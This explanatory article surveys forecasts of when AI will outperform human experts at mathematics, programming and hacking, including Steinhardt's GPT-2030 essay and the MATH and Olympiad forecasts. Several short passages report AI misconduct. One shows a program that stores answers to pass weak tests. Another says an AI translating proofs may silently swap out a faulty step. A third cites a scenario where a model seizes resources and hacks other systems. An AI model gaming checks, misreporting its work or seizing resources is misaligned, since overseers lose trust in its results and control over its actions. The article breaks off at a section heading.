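# Forecasts of when AI will exceed human experts in mathematics, programming and hacking

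## What a forecast of superhuman ability has to specify

Since about 2021, researchers, forecasting contests and scenario writers have published forecasts of when AI will exceed human experts in mathematics, programming and hacking. Many put the date around 2030. Events had already settled some of the forecasts by December 2026. Whether a forecast came true often depends on how it specifies the humans to be beaten, the task, the cost and the required reliability.

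The systems in question are mostly language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of text and code. Developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It can run a command, read the output, edit a file and run the command again, for minutes or days, without a person typing each step. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 competition problems with one point for each correct answer.

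Forecasts about mathematics mostly concern proving precisely stated claims, which is only part of a mathematician's work. Mathematicians also decide which statements are worth proving. Forecasts about programming cover both building software and maintaining it, which means finding faults in large programs that other people wrote, or changing one part without breaking others. Forecasts about hacking concern vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker misuse software, and exploits, which are working uses of those flaws. Attackers combine exploits to get from the open internet to the data inside a company's network. Defenders look for the same flaws so that they can fix them before attackers use them.

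### Which humans, and on what terms

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls super-human performance "a vague term" and lists four possible meanings: better than the average person at a task, better than the average expert, better than any human, or better than all of humanity together. Years of progress may separate one of these from the next. Morris and colleagues proposed a numerical scale, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. People still apply these labels differently. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* lists AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, as a virtuoso, while *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024),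 describing the same scale, rates it superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else.

A forecast of superhuman ability has to state the task and the human standard, which could be the median professional, the best individual or the whole field. A system is superhuman at the task if it does better than that standard.

The choice of human baseline can by itself determine whether a program counts as superhuman. Researchers used to score programs on Atari video games on a scale where a random player got 0% and a human who was roughly a beginner got 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the human world records on the same scale, and the median record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, a well-known program of the time, had a median score of 200%, which is twice the beginner's score but less than a twentieth of the median record.

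A forecast also has to specify how much time and money are allowed. An expert is harder to beat with a week per problem than with an hour, yet published human baselines seldom state the time limit. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks that test systems with questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and one of those stated a time limit. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found enough faults of this kind in language benchmarks to conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance on them. Showing that the systems were not superhuman would have required the same fair comparison, so there was no real evidence for that either.

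How many attempts a forecast should allow depends on how the ability will be used. One correct proof settles a conjecture, however many failed attempts came before it. An attacker may also need only one success, if nobody notices the failures. But a hospital can't use a records system that works only one day in twenty.

A forecast also has to specify whether it is about a task or a whole job. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored well on the American bar exam, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* points out that this did not make it able to practise law. People who do well on the exam tend to have the other abilities a lawyer needs, but nobody had shown that the same was true of language models.

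These choices can lead to very different conclusions about the same system. Suppose that a company collects 100 bug reports, each with a hidden set of tests that a correct repair must pass. It hires 200 professional engineers at $100 an hour and gives each of them four hours per bug, so each attempt costs $400. The median engineer repairs 50 of the 100 bugs and the best engineer repairs 80. For 97 of the bugs, at least one engineer finds a repair. An AI system costs $20 an attempt.

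| Standard | Humans | System | Does the system exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median professional, system gets one attempt per bug | 50 | 60 | Yes |
| Best individual, system gets one attempt per bug | 80 | 60 | No |
| Best individual, equal cost (20 attempts, $400 a bug) | 80 | 76 | No |
| Best individual, cost ignored (100 attempts, $2,000 a bug) | 80 | 90 | Yes |
| Whole field, cost ignored | 97 | 90 | No |
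| Median professional, repair must succeed in ten runs out of ten | 48 | 35 | No |

One newspaper could correctly report that AI had beaten the best engineer, and another that it had lost by 20 points. The score of 90 also depends on using the hidden tests to pick out the one good repair among 100 candidates. A company without such tests would have to pay an engineer to read all 100 candidates. No row in the table measures the whole job, because nobody asked the system to decide which bugs were worth repairing or whether the program needed a redesign. Some forecasters include some of these conditions in the milestone itself. The scenario *AI 2027* defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI that does the coding work of the best engineers, faster and in many copies at limited cost.

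### Why forecasters treat the three domains together

Writing a proof, a program or an exploit is often a verifiable task, meaning that a computer can check the result quickly and automatically. Proof-checking software checks each line of a proof. Tests run a program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Running an exploit on a copy of the target shows whether it gets in.

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, as Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. For example, a sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anybody can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

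Checkability matters for forecasts because developers can train on it. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, divides the training that follows a model's first pass over text into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate examples and teaches it form. Preference tuning teaches taste, with a learned judge standing in for human opinion. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks uses a program as the judge. The loop, which *ReSyn* (2026) sets out formally, goes like this:

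1. The training software draws a question that has a checker *V* attached to it.
2. The model generates several answers, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ.
3. The checker gives each answer a reward, *r*ᵢ = *V*(*a*ᵢ), which is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers with reward 1 become more likely and answers with reward 0 less likely. Then it draws another question.

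Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the sum of all prime numbers below 20 as an example question. A checker compares the model's final answer with 77. If the model writes eight answers and three of them end in 77, those three are rewarded, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in them. The model may train on the same questions hundreds or thousands of times. According to Lambert, the gains carry over to questions the model has never seen, and to some subjects outside the training set.

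Nobody in this loop shows the model how to add the primes. This matters for superhuman ability because a collection of human solutions contains nothing better than human solutions, whereas a checker will accept a better one if the model happens to produce it. But if all eight answers are wrong, all eight rewards are zero and the software has no correct answer to reinforce, so the method works only on models that already succeed now and then.

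It also rewards any solution that passes the check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an incorrect solution can pass, for instance by exploiting weak test cases. Lambert's programming example is a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, with tests for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A program that simply stores the answers 0, 1 and 55, without computing anything, passes all three tests.

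Wei derives what he calls the verifier's law from this asymmetry: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results track real quality, and solutions can be ranked. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that people proposed, and that most of those were easy to check. This evidence is weakened by the fact that, as Wei notes, a hard-to-check benchmark would be less likely to become popular, so the tasks that might have tested the law are mostly missing from the record. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it yields the testable prediction that AI ability should be uneven, with the largest gains where checking is easy. Within the three domains, AI would then be better at proving a stated theorem than at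 choosing a fruitful one, and better at passing tests than at writing code that a colleague can still follow in five years.

### What a Lean proof certifies

Proof assistants are the strictest checkers in mathematics, and Lean is the one mathematicians use most. A person or a machine writes out a full proof in Lean's programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Writers of such proofs can draw on a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. If Lean accepts a proof that contains no placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, the formal statement follows from those axioms and the definitions in the code. According to the official Lean manual,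 the software cannot establish whether the formal statement is the one its author intended.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and any *n* of at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but its natural numbers include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and the kernel would reject any proof of it. A reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code can also wrongly assume that its main theorem has been checked. OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026. In around 38 cases, by Xena's count, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

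A theorem can be proved in Lean even if the written proof it was translated from is wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI translating a proof into Lean may replace a faulty step with one that works, without saying so.

Lean can also certify software, and its proofs guarantee more than tests do. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, passed its test suite and then proved the code correct for every possible input. A program that merely stored answers, as in the Fibonacci example, would fail such a check.

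### Dates, ranges and what settles a forecast

A forecaster who publishes a date is summarizing a spread of probabilities. Suppose she thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and a 90% chance by the end of 2045. Her median forecast is the end of 2030, because she thinks the event is as likely to happen before then as after. Her 80% range runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2045. Ranges for dates are often lopsided like this, because an event can come only a few years early but may come decades late.

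If the event happens in 2028, her median was off by about two years, but her range included the date. One such miss is weak evidence about her skill, but ten would be stronger evidence. If her medians were well judged, the chance of ten unrelated events all coming before them would be about one in a thousand. Forecasts about AI are related, however, because one unexpected advance in training can bring forward dates in mathematics, programming and hacking at once. Ten early results in AI are therefore considerably weaker evidence than ten independent misses.

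People can agree on whether a forecast came true only if it has a resolution criterion, the observable event that settles it. "AI will be better than software engineers by 2030" doesn't specify one. Anybody with the bugs and the money could check this version: "By 31 December 2030, a model on public sale will repair more than 80 of these 100 bugs, with one attempt at each, for under $400 a bug." But a precise criterion may not measure what people cared about. A developer could meet this one with a model that had seen the 100 repairs during training, a fault that researchers call contamination.

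A benchmark can also become saturated, which means that the best systems score near the maximum and its scores hardly distinguish a good system from a better one. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies that use benchmark scores to show regulatory compliance should have to disclose whether the benchmark is saturated and whether anyone has tested it for contamination. Forecasters need the same information. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that a slowdown in scores just below 100% doesn't prove that AI progress has slowed, because the scores had almost no room left to rise.

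### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasting

In his lecture notes *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who in 2023 published a forecast of language models in 2030, distinguishes two ways to predict from past data. A zeroth-order forecast assumes that tomorrow will look like yesterday. If a student guesses that her homework will take 7 hours, but her last three assignments took between 12 and 16, she should plan for about 14. This works well when conditions are stable.

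Scores on AI benchmarks change over time. Suppose that the best score on one benchmark was 20% in 2024, 32% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. A zeroth-order forecast assumes no change, so it gives 44% for 2028. People tend to start from the current score and add a gain that feels reasonable, say 6 points, which gives 50%. A first-order forecast extends the past rate of progress, and two more years at 12 points a year gives 68%. Extended to 2031, the same rate gives an impossible 104%, so progress must slow before then.

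The forecaster must also choose whether to extend a constant yearly gain or a constant growth rate. If the longest task a system can complete goes from 1 hour to 2 to 4 in successive years, then adding the latest gain of 2 hours each year gives 12 hours four years later, while doubling each year gives 64. This choice strongly affects forecasts based on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that AI can complete.

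Trends do not always continue, and the notes contain an example from AI. The computation used in the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018. When Steinhardt updated the notes a year after writing them, the new record was only about twice the old one. He still thinks most people underestimate how long trends last.

Lewis's more basic objection is that we can learn little from a trend line in scores about how much ability has changed. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would say 50% better. Likewise, a rise from 44% to 56% on a benchmark may be a much larger or smaller advance in ability than a rise from 32% to 44%. A forecaster who correctly predicts a score of 68% for 2028 may therefore still not know how much better the system has become at the work.

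## Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 forecast of language models in 2030

Three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, applied first-order forecasting to language models as a whole. He described GPT2030, a hypothetical system with the abilities, speed and computing resources he projected for large language models in 2030. He expected it to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, to work about five times as fast as a person, and to run in a million or more copies that could pool what they learned. He called all this his median bet. He gave ranges from his 25th to 75th percentile for several figures, and warned that they were probably too narrow because he had worked out only the course of events he thought most likely.

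Steinhardt uses different human standards for mathematics and programming, and names none for hacking. In mathematics, he compares models with most professional mathematicians at proving precisely stated theorems. In programming, he uses a benchmark score that he thought would exceed all but the very best humans, though he cites no measured human score.

### Programming and the APPS benchmark

GPT-4 had beaten a strong human baseline on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, when tested on problems that appeared after its training data ended. It did less well on Codeforces, which runs programming contests, but DeepMind's AlphaCode had already matched the median competitor there. On APPS, a harder benchmark, AlphaCode scored 7.8% and a newer system, Parsel, scored 25.5%.

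*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021), which Steinhardt co-authored, introduced the APPS benchmark of 10,000 problems from public coding websites. Each problem describes in ordinary English what a program should do, and the model has to write the program. Most programmers with a year or two of experience can solve the introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string. Interview problems need less obvious algorithms, and competition problems are at the level of the most advanced school and university contests. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, a program must pass every test for its problem. By that rule, GPT-Neo, the best of the models tested, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems and none of the competition problems.

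Some of those successes were false. A few APPS problems have only two tests, and a program can pass both by luck if the only possible answers are yes and no. Hendrycks and colleagues manually checked the 18 problems with two or three tests that GPT-Neo passed, and found that 9 of the programs were wrong. They reported a false positive rate of under 1% because they divided the number of wrong programs by the number of problems of this kind that the model failed to solve. But GPT-Neo's overall score corresponds to about 56 solved problems out of 5,000, so roughly a sixth of its apparent successes were errors. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) also reported a high false positive rate on APPS.

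Steinhardt relied on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, to date the 80% mark on APPS. He cited a median year of 2027, apparently from a question opened in 2021 about when an AI would get more than 80% of competition-level programming problems right at the first attempt. The more exact Metaculus median is 8 April 2027, with quartiles at July 2025 and November 2029. Scores rose from about zero in May 2021 to 25.5% by June 2023, and at that rate they would reach 80% in late 2027, close to the Metaculus median. This extrapolation is crude, partly because AlphaCode wrote many candidate programs and discarded those that failed the example tests, whereas the Metaculus question is about the first attempt.

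The median date had not arrived by December 2026, and APPS had become a poor way to settle the question. *ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, of 41.3% on APPS and 20.9% on LiveCodeBench, a newer benchmark of contest problems. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists a LiveCodeBench score of 90.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The versions of the benchmark may differ, but a gap that wide suggests the best models could already do what the Metaculus question was about. A high APPS score today would also be weaker evidence than in 2021, because the problems and many solutions have been on public websites for years.

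### Hacking

Steinhardt had no benchmark or outside forecast for hacking. He argued that hacking ability should improve along with general coding ability, and that a model can search large codebases for vulnerabilities more thoroughly than people and on a much larger scale.

He also cited an article reporting that ChatGPT had generated polymorphic malware, which changes its own code to evade antivirus software. One reader replied that he had written such malware as a university project. Another pointed out that the article only sketched a design, in which the malware would request new code from ChatGPT while it ran. Steinhardt removed the link, leaving only the two general arguments to support the forecast.

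Readers also argued about who would benefit. Some thought defenders could run the same system on their own software and repair the flaws first. Others answered that many flaws stay unrepaired for years, and cited a study of 127 home routers in which 46 had received no security update in the previous year. A model that finds flaws better than any human could still help attackers most if owners don't install the repairs.

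### Mathematics and the combinatorics test

In mathematics, Steinhardt started from Minerva, a Google model that scored 50% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores had risen by more than 30 points in a year, and he expected more easy gains from better data, fewer arithmetic errors and the automatic translation of mathematics into formal languages like Lean. According to his later post *AI forecasting two years in*, the record on MATH was 69.6% by the end of that month. Metaculus predicted 92% on MATH by 2025 and gave 2028 as the median year for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in 2025.

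Those forecasts concern problems written for students. Steinhardt's own forecast about professionals is in a footnote, where he gives a 50% probability to the following outcome:

1. Somebody picks five theorem statements at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, a research journal on the mathematics of finite structures, and gives them to the mathematics faculty of the University of California San Diego (UCSD).
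2. GPT2030 solves a larger fraction of the five than the median faculty member does.
3. On the ones it solves, it also takes less than the median time.

The standard is the median professional, usually working outside their own specialty, who would be much easier to beat than a specialist. Most members of a mathematics department, for example, don't do research in combinatorics. If the median member proved none of the five theorems, a model could meet the second condition by proving one, and it would be unclear whose median time it had to beat. The footnote also sets no time limit and doesn't require theorems newer than the model's training data, so the model might already have read the proofs.

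The test is also easier than research in one way, because test takers know that the statements are true and have been proved, while a mathematician working on an open problem knows neither. AI systems have since solved open problems, so they would probably do well on the UCSD test, but nobody seems to have published results from it.

### How much work the copies could do

A company that has trained a model usually still has the chips, and it can use them to run copies of the model. Steinhardt therefore estimated how much work a trained model could do with the same amount of computation used to train it.

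OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3, its 2020 model. A forward pass, which produces one token (a word or part of a word), takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations, so the same amount of computation is enough for about 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes. To convert tokens into human work, Steinhardt assumed that people think at 380 words, or roughly 500 tokens, a minute. At that rate, a person who never slept would need about 3,400 years to think 9 × 10¹¹ tokens.

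Steinhardt combined a published projection of training computation with a lower one from Metaculus and estimated that a 2030 model would be trained with 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times as many as GPT-3. The amount of work the model can do grows much less, because larger models need more computation to run. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for using training computation efficiently, developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion, so 33,000 times the computation would train a model about 180 times larger on about 180 times as much data. Each token would take about 180 times as much computation to produce, so the training computation, if used to run the model, would produce only about 180 times as many tokens as GPT-3's would.

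| Step | Calculation | Human-years of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 × 10¹¹ tokens at 500 a minute | 3,400 |
| More training computation | × 180 | about 620,000 |
| Correction for GPT-3's size | × 4 | about 2.5 million |
| Correction for scarce training data | growth of about 100 instead of 180 | 1.8 million |

Steinhardt multiplies by 4 because GPT-3 was four times the optimal size under the Chinchilla law, and a model a quarter of the size would have produced four times as many tokens for the same computation. The last correction, a factor of 100, is mostly a guess about data. The growth factor might be 8 if developers could train only on high-quality text, or 300 if models wrote some of their own training data, which takes extra computation. Multiplying 3,400 by 4 and by 100 gives about 1.4 million. Steinhardt reports 1.8 million without explaining the difference, which is small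 compared with his range of 400,000 to 10 million.

Steinhardt writes that 1.8 million copies, each running at five times human speed, could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. That takes as much computation per day as running 9 million copies at human speed. But elsewhere in the essay he assumes only that training lasted less than 1.2 years, which guarantees enough chips for only 1.5 million copies at human speed. Those chips would take 1.2 years to do the same work, so finishing it in 2.4 months would require six times as many.

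Steinhardt also expected copies of a model to learn together. The copies have identical parameters, so a developer can apply what one learns to all of them, and a million copies would gather about 2,500 years of experience in a day. One reader objected that a model learning from its users gets whatever questions they happen to ask, rather than looking for gaps in its knowledge as a person does over years of study.

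Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made a similar estimate for OpenAI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*. They estimated that the company could deploy about 7 million digital workers on eight-hour days, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, and only for tasks that AI could already do. The central estimate equals about 2.3 million copies working around the clock, more than the minimum of 1.5 million that Steinhardt's assumptions imply for 2030.

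The estimate also provides a check on Steinhardt's conversion of tokens to work. If each token from GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, accomplished as much as a token of human thought, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of about 80 million workers. But according to Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute uses 30,000 in that time, so on such tasks Steinhardt's conversion overstates the work done per token by a factor of roughly 3 to 33. His forecast for chips seems to have been too slow, which partly offsets his apparent overestimate of what each token accomplishes.

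### Trading copies for speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so running more copies doesn't make any one copy finish sooner. In April 2023 Steinhardt measured GPT-4 at 370 words a minute, close to his figure of 380 for human thought, and the smaller GPT-3.5 at 1,200. His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with a range from half to 20 times. These comparisons all depend on the figure of 380, which counts words in the clipped phrases people think in. The study he took it from estimates that the same thoughts would come to about 4,200 words a minute if written out in full sentences. By that standard, GPT2030 would be slower than a person at his median forecast.

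A company can speed up a single copy of a model by spreading the arithmetic for each token over more chips, though this uses the chips less efficiently. In Steinhardt's formula, the company can replace *k*³ copies with one that is *k*² times faster, which reduces the chips' total output by a factor of *k*. With *k* = 5, it replaces 125 copies working at 5 times human speed with one working at 125 times human speed. For GPT-3, he calculated that using 576 chips instead of 8 could in principle make the model 72 times faster, and guessed that the gain would be about 30-fold in practice.

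The first version of the essay misapplied the formula. It converted 1.8 million copies into 360,000 running at 125 times human speed, each finishing a year's work in three days, but the formula gives 14,400 copies. The mistaken figure would have meant a fivefold increase in total output with no additional chips. The researcher Tom Davidson noticed the error, and Steinhardt corrected it.

Speed matters most for work that can't be split up. If a proof needs a year of consecutive thought, a million slow copies of a model may be less useful than one fast copy.

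### Which work such a system could take over

Steinhardt expected the largest effects on tasks that meet three conditions:

1. The task uses skills at which the model is strong relative to humans.
2. Any outside data it needs is quick and cheap to collect.
3. People can split it in advance into parts that the model does reliably, or a computer can score the results and so steer the model.

Mathematics meets all three. It needs no laboratory, and a checker can verify a proof. Steinhardt counted only about 3,000 mathematicians in the United States and thought GPT2030 could simulate at least ten times their annual output every few days. That figure measures hours of thinking, so it would mean ten times as many theorems only if the model's hours were as productive as the mathematicians'.

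Hacking meets the third condition in two ways. An attacker can split the work into many narrow searches, each for one kind of flaw in one program, and can easily check whether an exploit works. Having to interact with the target is a disadvantage, but the model could first practise by writing and testing exploits against open-source programs on its own machines. Developers now train models in a similar way, using reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks.

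Research on AI only partly meets the conditions. Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to run experiments and write them up by itself, with graduate students and scientists choosing the experiments and judging the results.

The conditions follow from three limits Steinhardt expected. First, the model's skills would be uneven. For example, he gave only a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-model Ferrari by itself. Second, experiments would still take time and money, however fast the model ran. Third, he guessed, very roughly, that GPT2030 could work for several human-equivalent days before somebody had to reset or redirect it, whereas the models of 2023 got stuck after a few thousand tokens.

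At five times human speed, three eight-hour days of work take about five hours. If each copy needed human intervention once in that time, a million copies would need about 200,000 interventions an hour, which no company could staff. Most of the 1.8 million years of labour would therefore be usable only where a computer checks the results, so the forecast for mathematics and hacking is much stronger than the one for work in general.

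A critic who posts on Twitter as xuan doubted that the superhuman abilities would appear. Experiments had shown that transformers, the type of neural network behind the GPT models, often learn shortcuts for multi-step problems instead of a method that works in every case. Xuan argued that more data and computation wouldn't fix this. Others replied that transformers can do more when people give them tools, and that seven years was long enough to invent something better. Xuan accepted that new designs might succeed, but said that the forecast should then state that it depends on them. This was a fair criticism of the argument, since most of Steinhardt's figures extend trends in scale, and developers have since changed their methods. The doubt about superhuman ability has held up less well, since by mid-2026 *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reported that AI had proved dozens of esoteric theorems.

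### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, thought Steinhardt's date was too late. He replied that if GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, the models of 2027 would already speed it up substantially, so systems with GPT2030's abilities would arrive before 2030.

If GPT2030 was seven years away at the mid-2023 pace of progress, and AI doubles that pace from mid-2027, the last three years of progress take a year and a half and the system arrives at the end of 2028 instead of mid-2030. Steinhardt's method allows for such adjustments. He corrected for a possible slowdown from a shortage of text, but not for AI's own contribution to research, although his essay predicts it. This objection is strong if faster coding and experimenting speed up research as a whole, and weaker if researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips or deciding what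 to try.

Kokotajlo also expected the limit on autonomy to disappear quickly. He thought that once a model could reliably work for a day on many kinds of task, the same skills would carry over to weeks, months and years. Another reader doubted this, arguing that workers check in with managers mainly because the managers' wishes change, and that greater ability doesn't remove that need. METR's time horizon measurements have since tested part of the dispute. *Hurtling through 2026* forecast in January 2026 which software tasks models would manage that year, and by early March the forecast already looked clearly too conservative. But METR gives models fixed tasks, so its results can't show how often a model needs to ask what its user wants now.

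Kokotajlo also complained that the essay left out the danger of such a system acting against human interests. Steinhardt wrote about this danger later in 2023, in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*. In one scenario, a model's overriding drive to acquire information leads it to seize resources and hack other systems.

Steinhardt does not appear to have scored the 2030 forecast himself, but he did score two one-year forecasts of benchmark results. He made them after an hour's discussion with his research group, as he describes in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. Both results fell within the range he expected. That is a good sign for the method over one year, which leaves little time for AI to change the pace of its own development.

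## Competition mathematics: forecasts for the MATH benchmark and the Olympiad

Before Steinhardt wrote his forecast for 2030, he had seen forecasters badly underestimate AI in mathematics. In August 2021 his research group commissioned a contest to predict scores on four AI benchmarks up to 2025. Less than a year later, the best score on MATH, the mathematics benchmark, was within two points of the forecast for 2025.

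MATH consists of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, each with one correct answer, such as a number or a formula. A program checks only the model's final answer, not its reasoning. When Steinhardt's group released the benchmark in 2021, the best model scored 6.9%. Among the few people the group tested, a computer science doctoral student who wasn't fond of mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. At least one person told the group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

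### The 2021 contest and Minerva

Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate forecasts, ran the contest. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Under the payment rule, forecasters earned the most, on average, by reporting what they really believed. But the prizes were small. Each benchmark had $5,000 for all four dates, or about $20 per date for each of the 60 to 70 participants.

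The combined forecast was that AI would solve 12.7% of MATH problems in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought this was surprisingly fast. He wrote that he would be impressed by a system that solved half the problems, and that reaching 80% by about 2028, as the trend implied, seemed wild.

On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, Google announced that its model Minerva had scored 50.3%. If Google had waited one more day, the record on the due date would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Even with that delay, Google would have nearly reached their 2025 forecast of 52% in less than a year, though they had expected this to take almost four.

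Google built Minerva by further training an existing language model on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva wrote out its steps before answering. It also attempted each problem many times, and Google took the most common final answer as its response. This voting helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If the correct answer is 7 and a model reaches it in 40 of 100 attempts, 7 wins the vote as long as no single wrong answer appears 40 or more times. Voting raised Minerva's score from 33.6% to 50.3%.

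The forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in school and professional subjects. They predicted 57.1%, and the result, 67.5%, also fell outside their 90% range. Their forecasts were about two points too low on a video-recognition benchmark and about four points too high on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering.

Low pay and an awkward website explain some of the error. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be, so some participants could not express as much uncertainty as they felt. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, later said that even with a better interface he would very probably have put 50.3% above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a forecast with no such limit. Minerva's score in 2022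 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

### Later forecasts, until MATH was saturated

The next forecast, which Steinhardt made himself in July 2022, was more accurate. The record a year later, 69.6%, was at his 41st percentile, so he had expected slightly more. He had also published his reasoning, which *AI forecasting two years in* checked against what happened. He had listed possible improvements and could easily imagine them adding 14 points in total. The actual gain was 19. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. He had also not considered that the next record-holder might be trained on less mathematical text than Minerva, and it used 1.5 billion tokens compared with Minerva's 26 billion. The two mistakes partly offset each other.

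In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs scored 84.3% on MATH, but the score didn't count because the forecast allowed no calculators. Some MATH problems come from an American contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a short program can often find the answer by trying all 1,000 possibilities, without any insight into the problem.

| Date | Forecast made in August 2021 | Leading score by then | System |
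|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Minerva |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | GPT-4 with further training |
| June 2024 | 31% | 91.1% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, mathematics version, choosing among 256 solutions |
| June 2025 | 52% | 97.3% | DeepSeek-R1, on a sample of 500 problems |

By 2025 MATH was saturated, and the best systems had passed the Olympiad medallist's 90%.

### Forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal

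The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get three problems in each of two sessions of four and a half hours, and they have to write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. About one in twelve contestants wins gold.

In November 2021, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI progress would be gradual or abrupt, and looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ. The best they found was whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano (2022) records in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. Christiano, a former contestant, had first looked up past problems and medal thresholds. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from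 2022 to 2025, and perhaps a 20% chance that one would win a bronze or silver medal.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation instead of money. Both thought gold was unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of evidence in his favour, because he had given that outcome twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

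Christiano also wrote that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to roughly 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt transition from 30% to 50%. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Larger groups were no more optimistic. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear war. They included experts in these fields and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on many kinds of questions. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the results, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three language benchmarks, including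 MATH, where superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the score that AI reached and experts gave it 21.4%.

On Metaculus, the median date for an AI winning gold at the Olympiad moved from about ten years away to about seven around the time of Minerva's release. By mid-2023 it was 2028. The most optimistic forecast came from a market on Manifold, where people bet play money. In early 2022, one trader lowered the market's probability of gold by 2025 from 58% to 40% by betting against it, which the trader considered a bargain. Few people had traded by then, so the market's probability is weak evidence of what a crowd believed.

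### From silver to a perfect score

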